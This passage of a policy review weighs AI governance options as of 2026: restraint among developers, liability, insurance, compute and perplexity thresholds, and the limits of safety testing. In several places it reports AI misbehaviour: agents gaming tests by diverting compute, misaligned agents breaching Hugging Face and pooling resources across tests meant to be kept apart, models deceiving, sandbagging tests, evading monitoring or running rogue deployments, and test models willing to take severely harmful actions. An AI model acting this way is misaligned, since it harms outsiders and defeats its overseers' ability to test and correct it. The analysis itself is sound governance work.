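In other recent models, companies sometimes slow down without being forced. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk disaster whenever their capabilities get ahead of safety, which improves steadily. They race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and slowing down can last, as in an assurance game, and faster progress on safety favours slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for high risks, where firms prefer to stop if and only if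 their rivals stop. But if they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the result is a war of attrition. Defenders of coordinated restraint conclude that a common rule may only need to reassure developers who would rather be careful, which is easier than forcing them to act against their interests.

### Whether markets would discipline AI without new rules

A firm loses money when its AI spends expensive computing power on something other than the firm's business, so one might expect owners and prices to keep misaligned AI under control. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines how far that works. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that each hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent puts part of it into useful work and diverts the rest to a task the owner never wanted, such as passing a test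 without solving the underlying problem. It maximises

*m* × profit + proxy score,

where the proxy score is what it gains from the unwanted task. The factor *m* is the share of profit that people expect to keep after a possible loss that hits all firms together. More diversion across the economy makes that loss likelier and so lowers *m*.

Prices restrain the agent. When AI does less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to divert less. The shared risk has the opposite effect. Suppose diversion raises the chance of losing half of all output from zero to 20%. Then *m* falls from 1 to 0.9, and useful work must earn 11% more for the agent to keep choosing it. Depending on which effect is stronger, an economy can settle into low or high diversion.

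Investors also ignore their own small contribution to the common danger. In an economy with one sector, Pinter finds conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off. An example with two sectors gives the opposite result, because extra AI capacity in one sector changes prices in a way that improves the behaviour of AI in the other. Defenders of restraint can cite the paper as evidence that markets miss part of the risk, but it gives only weak support for a single cap on everybody. It also gives more support for moving money from AI capacity into checking what AI does than for spending more on checks alone, because the latter raises wages and so weakens the effect of prices.

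Nobody knows how strong these effects are in practice. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little added common risk for now. AI models' answers about how misaligned AI is likely to be are rather weak evidence. Price discipline also works only if the agent places at least some value on its owner's profit.

### Whether a country gains security by dropping its rules

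Governments also compete to lead in AI. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Politicians who agree often add that a rival power will take the lead if their own country regulates. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it delivers none of the promised benefits, which are a lasting lead, faster innovation and a safer country.

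Abiri argues that a lead in AI does not last because AI is software and spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that removes its safeguards may lose them for good in exchange for a few months' advantage. As for innovation, clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty about liability. The best research on this point concerns environmental law, and a review that Abiri cites found that such laws generally had small effects on competitiveness. Finally, a country without safeguards exposes itself first to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, then to wider access to biological weapons, and eventually to systems nobody can control.

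The evidence on leads supports both sides. If rivals catch up in months, a country that slows down alone could lose its lead just as quickly, as Vance's side fears. But policy can affect how fast rivals catch up. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants to pair domestic rules with controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better security for models. If such measures work, a country can be more cautious at home. Environmental rules are only a loose guide to AI, since a car maker that meets an emissions standard late does not usually lose the whole market.

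Abiri is more persuasive on how racing harms the racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too, so the country may not even gain the advantage it sought. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They reject the usual assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing also tends to promote secrecy and make joint safety research much harder, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). This leaves the public with less information for deciding how much risk to accept.

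### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Most of these arguments depend on some estimate of the danger, and nobody has a reliable one. The precautionary principle, which is meant for such cases, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm.

Almost anything might go terribly wrong, so the principle needs limits. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took most of them from John Rawls's work on justice. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin, if:

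1. they have no probabilities they can trust;
2. they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could end in outcomes they cannot accept;
4. those outcomes are realistic threats and not just conceivable ones.

Advanced AI fits the first and third conditions fairly well. Sacks, who thinks the fears are becoming a panic, would deny the fourth. The second is the hardest for defenders of restraint to meet. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure existed. People waiting for such a cure care a great deal about the gain. A slowdown would postpone these benefits and a permanent ban would give them up, but even with a slowdown, some people would die before a cure arrived.

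In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more generally that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Slowing AI could likewise delay cures or allow a dictatorship to build the most powerful systems first.

Gardiner's conditions answer much of this objection because they confine the principle to a small class of choices. If only one option could lead to human extinction, maximin clearly favors the other. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower rule against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But the conditions don't resolve cases where both options have a realistic worst case that people find equally intolerable. Someone who thinks a slowdown could put the whole world permanently under an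 authoritarian state still has to estimate how likely each outcome is. Precaution therefore supports coordinated restraint better than a unilateral slowdown, since an agreement that included the rival state would remove much of the danger of authoritarian control.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate. They treat the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, as a general principle of international law. They derive the duty to regulate from the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On this view, a government cannot excuse inaction by pointing out that experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact content.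 A state that denies the principle's general legal force would reject the argument, and even a state that accepted the duty could try to meet it with a modest disclosure law. The argument may be most useful to campaigners and litigants who want governments to explain why they have done nothing.

### What people inside the companies asked for

In 2026, calls for restraint came increasingly from the AI industry itself. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, which nobody yet has, for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

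Amodei followed in September with a call for an actual slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

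Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023. He said models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's results also depend on the assumption that safety research would be productive, which Amodei supports with his own judgement rather than a measurement.

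Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns the plan into five principles for a federal law. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The table lists the principles beside the closest thing Anthropic has done without a law, drawing on Stanton, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

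| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders; power to block releases, internal use and training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
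| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access that an employee has | Evaluators already at work inside the company |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period, for which Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next | A 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks |

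The second principle goes well beyond SB 53. Amodei would also let states pass stronger laws in most areas. He would keep existing liability, so a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing it had complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Karpf welcomes the admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but objects to its source, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf argues that a society that takes the warnings seriously should not leave the remedy to the industry. By November Amodei had written something similar, that "no one should trust self-regulation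 by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors through hiring and publicity. But a company has to remain among the leaders to have this influence, and doing so pushes its competitors to develop AI faster too.

### What stands in the way

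Anthropic's own conduct shows how strong the commercial pressure is. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends, and The Straits Times attributes the gap partly to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November and soon dipped below their initial price. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

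Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait after each generation of models hopelessly small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would follow once AI begins to improve itself. The waits would then add at most 84 days in total, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than just slow down. Amodei defends the wait as an experiment that may grow longer, and argues that any delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

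A second obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

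The suit shows a problem for defenders of coordinated restraint. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams agree to slow down together, but a court could see such an agreement as a cartel that keeps better products from customers. A speed limit imposed by Congress would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement among themselves. Even a well-meaning developer therefore has a reason to ask for legislation, although it could in principle approach its competitors directly.

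That legislation would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His administration has accepted some milder coordination, including the accord with the companies and steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to work with Democrats.

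## The case for flexible oversight and preparation for failure

Even if Congress can pass a law, sceptics doubt that legislators know enough to decide well what it should require of developers. Some researchers share that doubt but still want regulation. They would require developers to look for hazards in their own work, have officials check how well they do it, and prepare for the times when this fails.

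### Making a company plan for its own hazards

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they affect. A technology-based rule prescribes a method, such as fitting a particular filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the company. Under management-based regulation, the company must study what could go wrong and write a plan to prevent it. Usually it must also follow the plan and keep records, and the regulator checks the planning.

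Food safety is one of the main examples in the case for flexible oversight. American meat processors have to map every stage of production, find the points where they can stop contamination, set a limit for each point and record what they do when something exceeds it. Inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

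The case for management-based rules is strongest when regulators cannot easily measure the harm, which makes performance rules hard to enforce, and when companies differ so much, or change their methods so fast, that no single technique suits them all. Where either condition is missing, a conventional rule may well do better. Advanced AI seems to meet both. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney, and training methods can change within months. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, therefore recommend management-based rules for AI. They would keep fixed rules for narrow, well-understood problems. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to offer crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

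The obvious objection is that companies would write their own rules. Coglianese and Lazer show why this can go wrong even when a company must follow its plan. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 to it on average. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will reveal a hazard that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix. The exercise is now worth minus $100,000, so the company would prefer to skip it. Regulators therefore need to require companies to plan thoroughly as well as to carry out their plans, and they need inspectors who can recognise a superficial plan. A company's expertise helps it find hidden hazards, but it also helps the company judge which ones an inspector would miss.

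California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own limit on risk, which gives it a reason to promise only what it would have done anyway.

Safety planning in the food industry has had mixed results. When the US Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had analysed their hazards incompletely. Yet salmonella in the meat it sampled fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that link planning laws to reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But food regulators could sample meat to see whether the plans were working, whereas AI regulators have nothing comparable to sample for a rare catastrophe, so a poor plan might look adequate for years.

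Regulators must also decide how specific their requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that specifies a test and how to run it. Rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, urgently building regulators' expertise and moving towards rules as practices become established. The EU has done something similar by putting general duties in the AI Act and the detail in a code of practice.

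Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. Most are easy to accept, such as that the risks are poorly understood and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The doubtful one is that regulators who know too little to write detailed rules can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. That would be difficult for the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit. If they can't do it, principles leave developers with wide discretion and nobody to check how they use it. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

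### Putting duties on the developer

A law must also say whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach duties to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. The law could cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, doesn't usually do anything that makes a drug riskier after it ships. Legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models.

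Tarn is a hypothetical developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its small one took 5 × 10²⁵. One possible law would attach duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another would attach them to any developer that spends more than $1 billion on research.

| Activity | Model-based law | Entity-based law |
|---|---|---|
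| Tarn releases its large model | Covered | Covered |
| Tarn runs 200 copies of its small model together as a team of agents | Not covered, since the small model is below the threshold | Covered |
| Tarn uses the large model internally to trade on financial markets, together with several smaller ones | Covers the large model but may miss risks from the combination | Covered |
| Tarn keeps a secret training method on a badly protected server | Not covered | Covered |
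| Tarn stops vetting the staff who maintain its safety systems | Not covered | Covered |
| Tarn abolishes its board's safety committee | Not covered | Covered |
| A start-up spending $30 million adapts somebody else's open-weight model to answer questions about viruses | Covered only if the law counts the original training | Not covered |

"Covered" means only that the law can reach the activity, and the legislature still has to write a duty that deals with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what that duty should be, with options ranging from regular disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. They prefer disclosure at fixed intervals, plus notice of major decisions, to disclosure with each new model, because developers constantly adjust and combine models and nobody can say exactly when one becomes new.

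The breakouts of summer 2026 strengthen their case. The EU may have trouble applying its Act to them, but a duty on developers to run their tests safely would apply at any stage of a model's development.

Tarn might try to escape by dividing its research among four subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. The start-up in the last row is a harder problem, because if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers, a law aimed at big spenders would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this.

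A mixed design could bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law once the developer trains one model above a compute threshold. It would have the same errors as the threshold, but it would at least cover Tarn's server and staff vetting. SB 53 already mixes the two kinds of trigger by using both training compute and the developer's revenue.

### Stating what a safety test assumes

Under either kind of law, a developer will probably defend its models by pointing to tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want it to state what those tests take for granted. A tester normally chooses a threat, designs a safer stand-in for the dangerous task and tries to get the model to do it. If Tarn's model cannot plan a harmless laboratory procedure, Tarn may conclude that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

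1. Tarn has thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one.
3. The testers got the best performance of which the model is capable.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, by consulting experts on the threat and giving its testers freer access to the model than customers have. They see no clear way to justify the second and third for an AI that acts on its own, which might reach its goal by a route that no human would take, or deliberately do badly on a test. Predictions about the next model need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for the developer to stop, which nobody can show at present.

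Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify these assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Publishing and justifying the assumptions is inexpensive and useful, because critics can challenge a stated assumption more easily than a general assurance that a model passed its tests. Barnett and Thiergart say their list is incomplete, and the breakouts suggest adding the assumption that the test itself cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory.

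For high-risk systems, the second part would require experts to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability, and Barnett and Thiergart say that several cannot be justified today. A regulator that applied their standard strictly would therefore halt much frontier development, the sort of pause Amodei rejects. Without the threat of a halt, companies could meet the requirement with standard wording. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that developers would have to withhold anything that could alert attackers to a new method.

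### Making developers pay, and insuring them

Another approach is to rely mainly on liability under tort law, which lets people sue for damages. Weil (2024) argues for this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

Weil accepts that ordinary compensation fails when the damages exceed what a developer and its insurers can pay. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system killing a million people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would order it to pay for the catastrophe it risked as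 well as for the harm it did.

Suppose one kind of failure gives Tarn a 10% chance each year of a $200 million accident and a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster costs society an average of $1 billion a year. Tarn is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so the disaster costs Tarn an average of only $10 million a year. To make up the $990 million difference, a court would have to add $9.9 billion to the damages for each accident. Tarn could pay that, and would then have a strong reason to prevent the failure.

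But the court would need to know the one-in-10,000 figure, and the two events would need a common cause. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might work to eliminate the small accidents but do little about the catastrophe. He would therefore give most weight to accidents whose prevention also makes the catastrophe less likely. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such accidents may be hard to find, that the damages would give developers a very noisy signal, and that this new use of punitive damages may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. The scheme would not cover a disaster that no smaller accident preceded. It also would not cover the pressure that one developer's speed puts on its rivals, as a post on the Institute for Law & AI blog acknowledges.

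Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice of his talk at Harvard College (2026). Because insurers pay for accidents, they have a reason to inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. But insurance also makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

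Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. In the earlier example, testing that cost $300 million was worth only $100 million to the company. The testing reduced the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, so it would also save $20 million on average for an insurer with $20 billion at stake. Even if the insurer passed on all of those savings through lower premiums, the testing would be worth only $120 million to the company.

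Trout's case for insurance therefore rests mostly on other failings, such as overconfident founders, the race for customers, and safety research that no company wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. Existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but they exclude or cap most catastrophic ones. He proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Tarn could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Critics of the insurance approach have found insurers encouraging empty paperwork and underpricing risk to win business, but a single insurer would have no competitor to undercut.

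Only governments are left to cover losses above $20 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private and public insurance for American nuclear reactors, with the federal government backing both. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favours a similar role for government in AI, with premiums that reflect each developer's risk. Trout notes that even for a disaster nobody would survive, a premium would act as a tax on risk and could fund safety work. Setting the premium would require guessing the disaster's probability, as courts would have to do under Weil's proposal. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers may dispute what counts as an AI incident.

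### Planning for a crisis

All of these measures will sometimes fail. If five developers each had a 99% chance of avoiding a serious failure in any given year, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten years would be about 39%. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' published policies concentrate on prevention. They specify when a company will add safeguards or hold back a model, but contain little about how it would work with others after a failure.

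Suppose a large model developed by Tarn copies itself onto rented computers. Tarn knows how to recognise the model, but only the cloud company can switch off the machines, and hospitals and power companies need a warning in case the model attacks them. SB 53 would require Tarn to alert the state, but that alert would not establish whether the cloud company was willing to disconnect thousands of paying customers to stop the model. The two companies might discuss that for the first time during the emergency.

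Older fields have arrangements for preparing for failures. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for governments to report outbreaks, nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, and designated American agencies bring together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would describe possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and regular exercises would test them. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

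Companies have little reason to prepare for failure alone. A company that prepares pays for it while everyone benefits, and a vague plan leaves more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Mengesha also cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. A registry would show companies how the others intended to respond, but the threshold would remain unknown.

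Mengesha doesn't expect worldwide agreement and would start within one country, or between two friendly ones, with procedures that others could join later. He also warns that the registry's scenarios might leave out the crisis that happens, that companies might file plans they couldn't carry out, and that everyone might feel safer than they were. Exercises would expose some of these problems if the authority were willing to embarrass the companies taking part.

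Preparation can also include strengthening likely targets of attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest developers, and they expect frontier models to help with the defence. A hospital network that can withstand an AI-assisted attack is safer no matter who built the model, even if the developer ignored every rule.

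The main objection is that some harm is irreversible. Early detection and a fast vaccine could save many people after the release of an engineered virus, but responders could do very little about an AI system that already controlled the computers and communications needed to stop it. Mengesha agrees that prevention deserves priority where human survival is at stake. Anyone who thinks the main danger is a rapid takeover of that kind has reason to spend most of the available money on prevention. The case for preparation is stronger if serious trouble is likely to begin with failures that people can still contain.

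## Whether rules can cover risks nobody has foreseen

A law can miss a danger because it doesn't cover the model that causes it, or because it covers the model but not the dangerous behaviour. Sceptics who argue from the Collingridge dilemma predict both failures, and AI now has enough of a record to test that prediction.

### Counting computation

Legislators have mostly singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶.

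A developer can estimate its count before training starts. Each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about six operations for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Two of them go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. So

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's.

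Nobody can list a model's dangerous abilities before the model exists, but its developer can estimate how much computation training will take from how many chips it has booked and for how long. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a rule that covers only large training runs leaves out universities and small firms, which cannot afford them. But in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested computation only as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous. They expected regulators to refine it, because better data and algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

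Reinforcement learning makes the threshold an even less reliable guide to a model's ability. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and its developer rewards the outputs that score well. SB 53 includes these operations in its total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more ability than one used for predicting text. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on text and 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total is below the EU's threshold, yet the model may write better code than one trained only on text with twice as many operations.

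Developers and customers can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. A training threshold does not measure these gains. Such gains mattered in the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that drove the breach used an enormous amount of reasoning effort and pooled discoveries and computing power across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

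No dangerous model is known to have fallen below a compute threshold in 2026. Leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, so the ones in the summer's incidents were very probably above both thresholds. Thresholds seem more likely to fail later, if small developers can reach the same ability cheaply. Entity-based triggers, which depend on a developer's spending, would miss those developers too.

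### Limits set by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead of the computation used to train it. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, after pretraining, the first stage of training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

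OpenAI measures its models' prediction loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 47%, a modest change in prediction that accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

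On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want developers to agree on these limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

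A limit on general ability could cover unforeseen risks because it doesn't require anyone to list the harms in advance. It also captures efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought it "directionally much better than just compute", but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

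In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve and three objections. Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out some of the figures behind the first objection, though the capability index is Anthropic's own.

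| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable by 12 points. The companies also test on different code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic, and only the trends are comparable. An outside body could solve the comparison problem by keeping a common test text, but the measure would still leave out reinforcement learning.

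These objections are very strong against a limit on loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So their positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. The bigger problem with OpenAI's proposal is that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

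### Which dangers people saw coming

People had named this kind of danger several times before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Anderljung and colleagues listed offensive hacking and evading human control in 2023. Before the July disclosures, METR judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to OpenAI's own models, and wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED.

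Some abilities have come as a surprise, although the well-known examples are minor. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* notes that large models mostly improve gradually as developers scale them up, but that some skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, improved sharply and unexpectedly. Users of an early ChatGPT found that it produced nonsense when asked to repeat certain odd words. Nobody had listed this behaviour as a risk, but it was too minor to need listing.

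### Why a clean test proves little

Testing can reveal an unexpected ability early, but it can't show that a model lacks an ability. If a model lies in one trial out of a hundred, the tester knows it can lie, but if it never lies, the tester can still only guess how it would behave in other trials.

If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that 100 tests will not reveal it. A million uses would produce the behaviour about a thousand times. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in *N*, a tester needs about 3*N* trials without a failure, so ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million trials.

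Even three million trials help only if they resemble the situations the model will meet. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admits that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. More runs of its old exercises would not have shown how Claude behaves in such an exercise. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Behaviour this common is easy to detect once somebody thinks of the right test.

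This is a serious problem for any rule that lets a developer proceed because its model passed a test. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said it will not designate any system as safe. The Centre recommends adding tools that don't depend on tests, such as liability and hardware controls.

### Three tests that reached the outside world

The best evidence about unforeseen risk comes from summer 2026, when three organisations testing AI agents found that the agents had acted against outsiders.

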